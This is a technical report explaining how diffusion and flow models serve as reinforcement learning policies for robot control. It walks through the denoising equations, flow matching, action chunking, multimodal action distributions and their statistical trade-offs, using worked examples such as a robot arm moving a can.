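# Diffusion models as policies in reinforcement learning: how actions are generated by denoising, and what it costs

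## Reinforcement learning policies and diffusion models: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward. The system's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. When actions are continuous quantities, such as how far a robot's hand should move, the usual policy is a neural network that outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the system draws its action from that curve. A diffusion policy replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model, the type of generative model best known for generating images. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise over several passes through a network to produce an action suited to the current situation.

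Researchers began using diffusion models as policies because these models can represent sets of good actions that a single bell curve cannot. However, each decision takes longer, and the standard training methods, which depend on the simple mathematics of the bell curve, no longer work without changes.

### A robot arm and a can

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a test suite called Robomimic. In one of its tasks, Can, a robot arm has to lift a drink can out of one bin and put it into a smaller one. The state s, which is the policy's input, consists of the can's position and orientation, both absolute and relative to the hand, and the pose of the hand and fingers. A harder version replaces the can's exact position with camera images. The action a is seven numbers. Three set how far to move the hand,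 three set how far to rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. The policy issues an action 20 times a second, and a conventional controller turns each one into joint torques at 500 times a second. The reward r is 1 when the can is in the target bin and 0 otherwise.

A policy, written π(a|s), is a probability distribution over actions for each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which gives the return:

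G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An experienced operator steering the arm by remote control took an average of 116 steps, or just under six seconds, to complete the Can task. With γ = 0.99, a success at that pace has a discounted value of about 0.31 at the start of the attempt. Discounting therefore favors faster successes, even though the task reward does not depend on speed.

The quantity that most algorithms estimate is Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A neural network trained to estimate it is a critic. Nobody can look up the correct value, so training relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

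Q(s,a) = E[ r + γQ(s′,a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

Here s′ is the next state. Suppose the hand is closing on the can, and the critic's estimate is 0.50 now and 0.53 one step later. The reward in between is 0, so the right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.53 ≈ 0.525, and the update raises the first estimate slightly towards it. Repeated over many recorded steps, these updates carry the value of success back from the target bin to the start of the task. Because the critic learns from its own estimates, its errors can compound. Two common safeguards are to compute the right-hand side with a slowly changing copy of the critic, and to train two critics and use the lower of their values. A method that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a critic is called an actor-critic method.

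### Where the experience comes from

In online reinforcement learning, the algorithm repeatedly updates the policy on data the policy gathers by acting. This can turn up actions that no demonstrator tried, but it uses a great deal of experience. To train a policy from scratch on the Can task, Mandlekar and colleagues ran a standard online algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, for 7.2 million steps, or 100 hours of arm movement at 20 steps a second. They used a more informative reward than 0 or 1, and the last few saved policies succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time. This much training is practical in simulation, and some physical tasks need much less. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time.

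Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, with no further contact with the environment. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the data, such as a person, a hand-written controller or an earlier policy. If the learned policy drifts towards actions missing from the dataset, the critic has to estimate their value without data, and no new trials can correct estimates that are too high. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) notes that running algorithms designed for online use on a fixed set of expert recordings can make the Q-values diverge.

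Behaviour cloning does not use the reward and treats control as supervised learning. In its simplest form, it trains the policy to minimise ‖π(s) − a‖², the squared distance between the policy's output and the recorded action.

Offline reinforcement learning uses more information than cloning, but whether it did better on the Can task depended on the data. With 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator, about 20 minutes of movement, cloning reached 95% success, while two well-known offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, reached 89% and 38%. On recordings from partly trained machine policies, BCQ beat cloning, 75% to 65%, and CQL almost always failed. Mandlekar and colleagues then built a dataset that should have suited the offline methods. For each of 100 starting positions, it had one demonstration that succeeds and one in which the operator throws the can out of reach. Cloning succeeded 64%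 of the time and BCQ 45%. Better offline algorithms have appeared since 2021, but these results show that a critic learned from recordings can do harm. The policy cloned from the human data already used a mixture of five bell curves instead of one.

### Why the bell curve is the default

With a few discrete buttons to choose from, a system could evaluate the critic on each and press the best. Seven continuous numbers rule that out, because searching a continuous space for the maximum of Q at every step is too expensive, as Choi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Online Diffusion Policy RL Algorithms for Scalable Robotic Control*, point out. So a separate network proposes the action. In a Gaussian policy that network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each action dimension, fourteen numbers in all for the arm, and the action is

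a = μ(s) + σ(s)·ε, with ε drawn from a standard bell curve

This form is convenient in three ways. Sampling is quick: one pass through the network and one random draw. The log-probability of any action has a short formula,

log π(a|s) = −Σᵢ [ (aᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ + ½ log 2π ],

and policy-gradient methods need exactly this, since they raise the log-probability of actions that turned out well. Soft Actor-Critic needs it too, to measure how random the policy is. Finally, the action is a smooth function of μ and σ once ε is fixed, so an algorithm can ask the critic which way to shift the action for a higher value and pass that gradient straight back into the network. This last step is the reparameterisation trick, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives it as the reason Soft Actor-Critic uses a Gaussian.

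A diffusion policy is harder to work with than a Gaussian policy in three ways. Sampling an action takes many denoising passes, typically 50 to 100 according to Choi and colleagues. The log-probability of an action has no closed formula. The gradient can still be computed, but it has to be backpropagated through every pass, which uses a lot of memory and can make it vanish or explode. However, a Gaussian has only one peak, so it fits badly where several distinct actions are good and the ones between them are not.

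### The objective behind most of the methods

Simply maximising Q would put all the probability on whichever action has the highest estimate, including an action whose estimate is wrong. Most algorithms therefore add a penalty for straying from a reference distribution ν. For a given state, and holding Q fixed for the moment, they maximise

J(π) = E[Q(s,a)] − λ KL(π‖ν), with a drawn from π

KL(π‖ν) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(a|s) − log ν(a|s) over actions drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The temperature λ sets how much the penalty counts.

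This problem has an exact solution, and a short derivation finds it. Define a new distribution p by reweighting ν:

p(a|s) = ν(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q = λ(log p − log ν + log Z). Put that into J and the log ν terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖p)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = p. So the best policy is p itself:

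π*(a|s) ∝ ν(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Suppose the arm can grip the can from the left or from the right. The reference policy puts 80% on the left and 20% on the right, while the critic's values are 0.5 for the left and 0.6 for the right. As λ decreases, the solution shifts from the reference toward the grip with the higher critic value. The right grip gets about 22% at λ = 1, about 40% at λ = 0.1 and 97% at λ = 0.02.

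*FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods partly by their choice of ν, and three choices cover most of the field. If ν is uniform over all actions, the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which suits online learning because random actions help the agent explore. If ν is the policy from the previous round of training, the penalty limits how far each update can move the policy. Gao and colleagues call this policy mirror descent. It is also used mainly in online training, where a large change can ruin a working policy. If ν is the behaviour policy, the solution gives zero probability to any action the behaviour policy would never take, because the solution multiplies by ν, which is zero for those actions. In theory, this protects offline learning from the critic's guesses about unfamiliar actions, but in practice ν is itself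 a learned approximation.

The solution π* can have several peaks, which a Gaussian can't match because it has only one. Soft Actor-Critic therefore looks for the Gaussian closest to π*, as measured by the same divergence. A diffusion policy can in principle match π* itself, but it is harder to train than an image generator, which learns from a stock of images. π* is given only as a formula, with no sample actions to train on, and Z is generally too hard to compute. Much of the difference among training methods for diffusion policies is in how they handle this problem.

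### Diffusion models and flow models

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. During training, random noise of a randomly chosen strength is added to a real example, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a sample, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean sample is left. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write in *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* that these models produce better samples and train more stably than earlier generative models, and that they can represent any normalisable distribution. Being able to represent a distribution does not mean that a network will learn it accurately from a limited dataset.

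A flow model also turns noise into data, by learning a velocity. Given a partly noisy sample and a time, the network outputs the direction in which the sample should move, and generation follows those directions. According to Gao and colleagues, the two types of model differ mainly in how they schedule the noise and in what the network predicts, and one kind of prediction can be converted into the other. In this report, "diffusion policy" therefore includes flow policies, except where a difference between them matters.

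### Policies and planners

A diffusion policy turns noise into an action, given the current state. For the arm, the output is seven numbers, or seven for each action if the policy produces a short sequence of actions at once.

A diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory of states and actions. The best-known example is Diffuser, introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022). It denoises an array in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. In the can example, the plan includes where the can and the hand will be at each time step. After each denoising step, Diffuser resets the first state to the robot's current state, and a separate model of the return pushes the plan towards higher reward. The robot executes the first action and then plans again from the new state. Because the reward model is separate, the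 same trajectory model can serve several tasks. But unlike a policy that generates only actions, the trajectory model also has to learn how the world responds to them.

### The test suites

Most published comparisons use a few simulated benchmarks with different scoring scales, so a ten-point gain can be large on one and small on another.

- D4RL, by Fu and colleagues, is a collection of recorded datasets for offline learning, from mazes to a simulated hand, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. *Minari* (2026) now hosts versions of the datasets.
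- Gym-MuJoCo is a set of simulated walking and running bodies, among them Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, on the MuJoCo physics engine. Online studies train on it directly, and D4RL supplies recordings of varying quality for the same bodies.
- The DeepMind Control Suite, which *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced, is a wider range of continuous-control tasks on the same engine, with total scores between 0 and 1000.
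- Isaac Lab, which NVIDIA describes in *Isaac Lab* (2025), is a robot simulator that runs many copies of an environment in parallel on graphics processors, which suits online methods that need a lot of fresh data.
- Robomimic, the source of the can, has five simulated and three real manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, and its score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

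## How a diffusion policy turns noise into an action

A diffusion policy learns from recorded pairs of states and actions, such as a state from the Can demonstrations and the seven numbers that moved the arm at that moment. Its network, called the denoiser, takes the state and a noisy action as input. To choose an action, the policy uses the denoiser to remove the noise in K steps.

Most diffusion policies use equations that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) worked out for images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the image with an action and gave the network the state as an extra input. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, did the same for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations.

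### Adding the noise

Write a^0 for the recorded action and a^k for its noisy version at step k, where k runs from 1 (barely noisy) to K (almost pure noise). Then

a^k = √ᾱ_k · a^0 + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε, with ε drawn from a standard bell curve

Here ᾱ_k is the share of signal left at step k, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k grows. The formula gives the noised action at any step directly from the recorded action, so the training code never has to add the noise one step at a time.

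The list of values ᾱ_1 to ᾱ_K is the noise schedule, which the designer fixes before training. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps for images. Chi and colleagues used 100 and a "squared cosine" schedule, in which ᾱ_k is roughly cos²(πk/2K), or about 0.8 at step 30 and 0.2 at step 70. Wang and colleagues wanted far fewer steps, because each one requires a network pass at decision time. In their schedule, multiplying out the steps leaves a signal share of e^−5.05, about 0.6%, whether K is 5 or 100, so each step has to remove more noise when K is small.

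Chi and colleagues rescale each action dimension to between −1 and 1 because their sampler clips its estimate to that range at every step. The more common rescaling, to zero mean and unit variance, would put some actions outside that range, so the sampler could not produce them.

### The denoising loss

For one training example, the code picks a recorded pair (s, a^0), a random step k and a random ε, and forms a^k. It then runs the denoiser ε_θ once and adjusts the weights θ to reduce

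L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(a^k, s, k)‖²

Computing the loss takes one network pass per example, regardless of the number of denoising steps, K. The loss contains no reward, so minimising it amounts to behaviour cloning with a more flexible policy, and learning from rewards requires additional methods. Ho and colleagues derived the loss from a bound on the log-likelihood of the data. The derivation gives each step its own weight, but they dropped the weights because doing so improved the images.

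A network that minimises squared error learns averages. Many recorded actions could have produced the same noisy action, and the lowest loss comes from outputting the average noise over all of them, each weighted by its probability. Rearranging the noising formula turns this output into an estimate of the clean action:

â = (a^k − √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_k

The noise prediction ε_θ also gives the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy actions, which equals −ε_θ/√(1 − ᾱ_k). *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) shows that the score points from the noisy sample towards the average clean one. In the notation used here, it points towards √ᾱ_k · â.

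### Removing it again

To go from step k to step k−1, the policy computes

a^(k−1) = (1/√α_k) · [ a^k − (1 − α_k)/√(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε_θ(a^k, s, k) ] + σ_k z

where α_k = ᾱ_k/ᾱ_(k−1) is the share of signal that noising step k lets through on its own, and z is fresh random noise. The bracket subtracts the part of the estimated noise that belongs to step k. The factor 1/√α_k scales the signal back up, since noising had shrunk it. The last term puts a little noise back, because many values of a^(k−1) could have led to a^k and the rest of the formula gives only their average. Ho and colleagues tried σ_k² = 1 − α_k and also a smaller value, that number times (1 − ᾱ_(k−1))/(1 − ᾱ_k), with similar results. The final step adds no noise.

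*Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats the policy as a continuous-time random process whose drift depends on the score. On this view, the number of denoising steps, K, only sets how finely the computer divides up the process.

At decision time the whole procedure is short:

1. Encode the state. With camera images, this means running an image network.
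2. Draw a^K from a standard bell curve, one number per action dimension.
3. For k = K down to 1, run the denoiser on a^k, the state and k, and apply the update.
4. Convert a^0 back to the robot's units and execute it.

The denoiser takes the state as input on every pass but, unlike Diffuser, does not generate states. Because the state stays fixed during denoising, Chi and colleagues' policy runs its image network only once per decision, regardless of the number of denoising steps. The resulting features rescale the activations in each layer of the denoiser or, in the transformer version, enter through attention.

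Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works with a sampler that adds no fresh noise:

a^j = √ᾱ_j · â + √(1 − ᾱ_j) · ε_θ(a^k, s, k), for any step j below k

This update takes the estimate of the clean action and mixes the estimated noise back in at the lower level j. Because j can be lower than k−1, the sampler can skip steps. On physical robots, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps and used 16 or fewer to generate actions. The only randomness is now in the starting noise, so the same noise in the same state always gives the same action.

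### Two actions, worked by hand

Suppose that for some state the data hold two equally likely actions, +1 and −1. The first moves the hand past an obstacle on the right and the second on the left, while 0 drives straight into it. The best possible denoiser for this case has an exact formula, so no network is needed. A noisy action a came from +1 with a weight proportional to exp(−(a − √ᾱ)²/(2(1 − ᾱ))), and from −1 with the same expression but a plus sign in the bracket. The common factors cancel, and the average clean action is

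â = tanh( √ᾱ · a / (1 − ᾱ) )

Take ᾱ = 0.2 and a = 0.5. The probability that the clean action was +1 is 63.6%, and the average is 0.27, which lies between the two actions and matches neither. The estimated noise is (0.5 − 0.447 × 0.27)/0.894 ≈ 0.42. A deterministic step to ᾱ = 0.8 then gives

0.894 × 0.27 + 0.447 × 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The noisy action has barely moved, but the noise is now half as large, so a value of 0.43 is much stronger evidence for +1. The probability of +1 is now 98%, and the new estimate of the clean action is 0.96. Starting from −0.5 instead gives an estimate of −0.96.

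Stopping after the first pass would have returned 0.27. A single pass from pure noise does worse, because ᾱ is 0 and the formula returns tanh(0) = 0 whatever the noise was. Pure noise contains no information about the clean action, so the result is the average of the two actions, which is also what plain behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss would output. Each later pass works on a less noisy action, which fewer clean actions could plausibly have produced, until the average covers only one of them.

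On the same numbers, the stochastic update with the smaller choice of σ_k steps from ᾱ = 0.2 to 0.8 and gives 0.29 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.43. The result is below zero about one time in four, and the sample is then likely to end at −1. A step this large is also inaccurate, because the exact distribution of the less noisy action has two peaks, near 0.90 and −0.78, and the update replaces them with a single bell curve centred between them. Song and colleagues explain that the bell curve is a good approximation only when there are many small steps, which is why the original sampler needs so many.

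*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses this two-point dataset under stochastic sampling. It shows that the random noise added around ᾱ ≈ 0.41, or about step 55 of 100 on the cosine schedule, almost entirely determines which action comes out. Before that point, each update pulls the sample back towards 0, and well after it, each update pulls the sample towards the nearer of the two actions. With the deterministic sampler and an exact denoiser, the sign of the starting noise determines the action.

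### The flow-matching version

Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, proposed a training method that includes the usual diffusion paths as special cases and also allows simpler ones. The simplest is a straight line, and Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the form that robot policies commonly use. Time runs the other way from k, with t = 0 for pure noise z and t = 1 for the recorded action a:

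x_t = t·a + (1 − t)·z

The velocity along this line is a − z, and the network v_θ learns to predict it:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(x_t, s, t) − (a − z)‖²

To generate an action, the policy sets x to a random z, then repeatedly adds h·v_θ(x, s, t) to x, where h is the step size. Pan and colleagues use nine steps.

The generated path can curve even though the training lines are straight. In the two-action example, the exact velocity is (â − x)/(1 − t), with â = tanh(t·x/(1 − t)²). Starting from 0.5, one step lands on 0, as before, while two steps end at 0.46 and four at 1.00. The four-step path runs 0.50, 0.38, 0.31, 0.42, 1.00. It first moves towards the average of the two actions, then turns towards +1 once the noise is low enough. Training lines to both actions pass through each early point, so the network can only learn their average direction. Lipman and colleagues likewise caution that their path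 is optimal for each example but not necessarily for the whole flow.

A network can predict the noise, the velocity or the clean action. Any of these predictions can be converted into the others, but the choice affects how well the network trains. Ho and colleagues chose noise after predicting the clean image did worse in early experiments. *CogACT2* (2026) presents a robot model that combines flow matching with a network that predicts the clean actions.

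### The log-probability of an action

Drawing an action from a diffusion policy takes one path from noise to action. Finding the probability density of that action takes every path that could have ended there:

π(a^0|s) = ∫ p(a^K) · p(a^(K−1)|a^K, s) · … · p(a^0|a^1, s) da^1 … da^K

In the two-action example, a stochastic sampler can reach 0.96 by staying positive throughout or by dropping below zero and coming back, and both paths contribute to the probability density of that action. For the arm's seven numbers and K = 100, the integral over all such paths has 700 dimensions. It has no closed-form solution because every factor contains a neural network. Choi and colleagues note that the policy's entropy has no closed form either.

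The probability of one complete denoising path is easy to compute. Each factor is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the log-probability is a sum of K simple terms. Wang and colleagues define their policy as this distribution over whole paths, and some reinforcement learning methods train on it directly. The probability of the final action a^0 requires an integral over all the paths that end there. Ho and colleagues avoided this integral by training on a bound on the log-probability.

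The density of an action is easier to compute for a flow policy. In the limit of small steps, exactly one starting noise leads to each action, so the density follows from the change-of-variables rule that Lipman and colleagues use. The rule corrects the density of the starting noise for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way. This requires running the flow backwards from the action and differentiating the network at every step, which takes far more computation than the one-line formula for a Gaussian policy.

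### Generating several actions at once

Chi et al.'s Diffusion Policy denoises a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, rather than a single action. On the Can task, it takes the last two observations, generates the next 16 actions together, executes the first 8, and then starts again from fresh noise. At 20 actions a second, it replans every 0.4 seconds. The equations stay the same, but a^0 now stands for the whole chunk of 112 numbers, seven per action.

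One reason to generate actions in chunks is consistency. In the Push-T task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and from some positions it can go round the block on either side. A policy that draws each action independently may go left on one draw and right on the next, and so jitter. A chunk commits the robot to one side for several steps, by which time the hand has usually moved enough to make that side the obvious choice. Chunks also help when the demonstrations contain pauses, because according to Chi and colleagues, policies that generate one action at a time can overfit to these pauses and get stuck. Chunks make the policy more tolerant of delay as well. In their simulations, performance held up with a lag of up to four steps between the last observation and the first action.

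The robot ignores new observations while it executes a chunk of actions. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions at a time worked best on most of their tasks, and that much longer stretches lowered performance because the robot reacted too slowly. Pan and colleagues compared policies on 28 benchmarks and found that chunk length and network architecture had a large and consistent effect on performance.

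Later robot policies also generate actions in chunks, but use much larger networks. Vision-language-action models build on a large model pretrained on images and text, and output robot movements. *π0* (2024) describes one that uses flow matching to generate a chunk from two or three camera images, a language command and the robot's joint angles. The model in *CogACT2* generates 30 actions at a time. Chunks also help these models because one pass through the large model is slow, and a chunk spreads that time over many control steps (*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, 2026). The robot either executes the chunk without using new observations, or generates overlapping chunks and averages them to reduce jitter. Averaging has the same weakness as the one-step sample above, since if one chunk goes left and another goes right, their mean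 points at the obstacle.

*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) still generates actions in chunks, but its flow starts from the actions the robot has just executed instead of from Gaussian noise. The network learns to transform those actions into the next chunk. Standard flow policies can take a lot of compute to train, and each extra pass through the network delays the robot, so the method aims to reduce both.

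## Which action distributions a diffusion policy can represent

A diffusion policy can represent a multimodal action distribution, which has more than one separate cluster of likely actions, or mode, for the same state. It can do this because repeated denoising moves each sample towards one recorded action or another. How useful this is in practice depends on whether good policies need several modes, and on how cleanly the network can separate them, given that its output can change only so fast as its input changes.

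### Mode averaging

Suppose the two equally common actions from before, +1 and −1, each have a small spread with a standard deviation of 0.1. Cloning these data with a Gaussian policy means finding the bell curve that makes the recorded actions most probable. That curve has the mean and standard deviation of the data, 0 and about 1. It peaks at 0, an action nobody took, which is called mode averaging. About 57% of its samples lie between −0.8 and 0.8, compared with about 2% of the recorded actions.

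Whether a Gaussian policy spreads across several modes or settles on one depends on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence being minimised. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data‖policy), which heavily penalises giving almost no probability to a recorded action but barely penalises putting probability in empty regions. Training against a critic usually minimises the reverse, KL(policy‖target), which penalises putting probability where the target has almost none. A Gaussian then tends to settle on one mode, though not reliably. *HA-DiPO* (2026), which studies robots that carry loads together, trained policies directly on a known reward with peaks at +1 and −1. The diffusion policy kept both peaks in all three training runs, while the Gaussian policies either spread over the low-reward interval or concentrated on one peak. The objective, expected reward plus a bonus for randomness,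 reached 0.83 for the diffusion policy and averaged 0.65 for the Gaussian.

*Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows a similar effect in a navigation task with symmetrically placed goals. From a position midway between goals, the Gaussian policy barely moved because the pulls of opposite goals cancelled out. The diffusion policy set off towards different goals on different attempts. The Gaussian policy could also have represented a good solution, centred on one goal, but training did not find it.

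### Four clusters in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of policy on a bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with a single decision. Each action is a point in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The dataset holds 10,000 actions from four equally common clusters, centred 0.8 from the middle of the square at the top, right, bottom and left. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.05.

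In the first experiment, on behaviour cloning, the diffusion policy reproduced all four clusters using 50 denoising steps. The Gaussian policy covered them with a single wide distribution. Its best fit is centred in the middle of the square, with a standard deviation of about 0.57 in each direction, so only about 5% of its samples land within 0.15 of a cluster centre, compared with 99% of the data.

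Two more flexible alternatives also did badly. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which turns a random code into an action with a single network pass, found the four clusters but put a lot of probability between them, and in some training runs it missed a cluster. A squashed Gaussian trained to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples, placed its actions near the edges of the square.

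Wang and colleagues then gave each recorded action a noisy reward whose average depended on the action's cluster and was highest for the bottom one, and compared offline algorithms built on these policies. TD3+BC, which adds a cloning penalty to the critic's objective, did not converge on the bottom cluster because its Gaussian-style penalty pulled it towards the empty middle. BCQ, which makes limited adjustments to actions from a CVAE, put most of its actions at the four diagonal corners, where its CVAE had wrongly placed probability. BEAR, which uses the MMD penalty, scattered its actions. Their own algorithm, Diffusion-QL, which adds the critic's value to the denoising loss, converged on the bottom cluster.

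They also varied the number of denoising steps from 2 to 50. Cloning improved steadily with more steps and matched the data closely at 50. Diffusion-QL needed fewer steps, probably because its final policy has to cover only one cluster. With 2 steps, a few of Diffusion-QL's actions still landed where there were no data.

Wang and colleagues designed the bandit to have separated modes, and they present the results as scatter plots, not scores. They did not compare the diffusion policy with a mixture of four bell curves, which would fit the data exactly because the data were drawn from one. Mandlekar and colleagues had already used mixtures of five in their cloned policies. But the number of components in a mixture must be chosen in advance, and Vu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning*, note that mixtures can cause numerical and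 optimisation difficulties. The bandit therefore shows that a diffusion policy can find the modes without anyone specifying how many there are.

### When the best policy is deterministic

An optimal policy may not need several modes. The expected value of a random choice is an average of its options' values, so it never exceeds the value of the best option. If the true values of the two grips on the can are 0.5 and 0.6, the arm should always use the second. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, accept that a deterministic policy is optimal under full observability, and Vu and colleagues build their theory on the same fact. A Gaussian policy can represent such a policy by shrinking σ towards zero. A richer distribution is still useful for staying close to mixed data, exploring, and keeping alternatives open while values are uncertain.

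When offline learning keeps the policy close to the data, the exact solution multiplies the behaviour policy ν by exp(Q/λ), so any error in the model of ν carries into the result. Suppose the recorded actions are exactly +1 and −1, equally often, and the critic's estimate is Q = a/2. With the true ν and λ = 1, the solution puts 73% on +1 and 27% on −1. Now replace ν with its Gaussian fit, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying by exp(Q/λ) gives another Gaussian with the same width and mean 0.5/λ. At λ = 1, its most likely action is 0.5, which lies between the two recorded actions. At λ = 0.25 it is 2, far outside the data, while the true solution puts 98% on +1. The correct policy is then almost deterministic, but finding it still requires a multimodal model of the data. Wang and colleagues point out that datasets are often mixed in this way because several people or policies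 contributed, and experts may act differently from amateurs.

An online learner must explore because it does not yet know which action is best. In *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) constructed a task in which a Gaussian policy stops exploring too soon. The reward for an action a in the starting state is −10a² plus two narrow peaks at −0.5 and +0.5, which lift the reward there to about 0.2. Each attempt near −0.5 also has a chance of at most 0.5% of reaching a goal state worth 20,000. After discounting, that makes −0.5 worth about 10, but the learner needs about 200 attempts near it, on average, to reach the goal for the first time.

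In each round, the algorithm multiplies the current policy by exp(0.01·Q). When Zhang and colleagues allowed policies of any shape, probability built up around both peaks until the learner reached the goal, and the policy then settled on −0.5. With a Gaussian policy, the broad penalty −10a² outweighed the narrow peaks, so the policy stayed centred on 0 and narrowed. They prove that, with 32 actions per round and a starting variance of 0.1, each round before the learner reaches the goal raises 1/σ² by at least 0.128, and the probability of ever reaching the goal is at most 45%. If n agents must all succeed, the probability is at most 0.45ⁿ, which is about 20% for two agents and under 2% for five.

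The numbers come from a task designed so that a Gaussian policy would fail, and the proof assumes accurate value estimates. A diffusion policy also benefits from being able to represent several modes only if training preserves them. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a task with the same two equally good actions in every state. DPPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion policies, ended with a single mode, while the paper's own diffusion methods kept both. Maximizing return alone does not favor keeping both actions, since either one earns the same reward.

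Keeping several actions possible helps when the value estimates may be wrong. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent trained on limited data is like one that cannot fully observe its task, because several versions of the task are consistent with what it has seen. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can then do badly. In the paper's example, an agent guesses the label of an image until it gets it right and loses a point for each mistake. A standard algorithm learned to give the same answer every time, so if its first guess on an unfamiliar image was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely. An agent that guessed at random after its first mistake did better.

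If the critic's value of 0.6 for the right grip on the can is an error and that grip always slips, a deterministic policy likewise keeps choosing it. The reweighted policy from the background section, at λ = 0.1, chooses the left grip 60% of the time, so it has a 94% chance of trying it within three attempts. *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (2025) gives a similar example, a maze in which a policy that has learned only the shortest route fails when that route is blocked. However, an agent can also avoid repeating failures by remembering them. Another agent that Ghosh and colleagues tested ruled out each label that had already failed, which is close to the best possible strategy and involves no randomness.

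Haarnoja and colleagues point out that multimodal policies are also useful before the final task is known, because a robot that has learned many ways of moving forward has a good starting point for learning a particular one, such as running or bounding.

The argument for staying close to mixed data is the strongest of the three because it holds even when the final policy is deterministic. The other two depend on the task and on an objective that rewards variety.

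### How steep a denoiser should be

To concentrate its actions tightly, a diffusion policy needs a denoiser whose output can change sharply with its input. The usual measure of this sharpness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. Vu and colleagues limit this constant to at most L and work out how well the resulting policies can perform. Their paper writes the limit as K, which in this report is the number of denoising steps.

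They treat denoising as a process in continuous time. The drift f, which does the work of the denoiser, moves the action while random noise of strength σ disturbs it:

da = f(t, a, s) dt + σ dB, with ‖f(t, a, s) − f(t, a′, s)‖ ≤ L‖a − a′‖

A diffusion policy can concentrate its actions near an optimal action a* by using a drift of roughly f = L(a* − a), which pulls the action towards a* with strength L. The noise spreads the actions out, so their variance settles at about σ²/(2L) per dimension. With σ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.1 at L = 50 and 0.05 at L = 200. If the value falls off quadratically around a*, the loss in value is proportional to this variance, so it shrinks as 1/L.

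Vu and colleagues also prove that no other drift with the same limit can improve on the 1/L rate. In the final 1/L of time, noise adds a variance of order 1/L, which the drift is too weak to remove. The result also holds when a state has several optimal actions. It requires noise throughout the process, so it does not apply to flow policies or the deterministic sampler. It also does not show an advantage over simpler policies, since a Gaussian can approach a single best action by reducing σ.

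A steeper drift also needs more data. Small changes in the network's weights can then produce very different actions, which gives training more room to fit accidents of the sample. For a drift network of size p, a state with m dimensions and n sampled trajectories, the shortfall in value is, up to constants and logarithms,

1/L + p^(−2/m) + √(pL/n)

The terms are the error from limited steepness, the error from limited network size and the statistical error. Making the first two equal gives p = L^(m/2). Setting the third equal to 1/L then gives L = n^(2/(m+6)), so the shortfall scales as n^(−2/(m+6)). Halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data for a state with two dimensions and 256 times as much for a state with ten.

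The statistical error stops growing with L if the drift always pulls any two actions closer together. The shortfall then shrinks faster, as n^(−2/(m+4)), and any sufficiently large L works. But separating two modes requires a drift that pushes apart actions on either side of the midpoint between them, which violates this condition.

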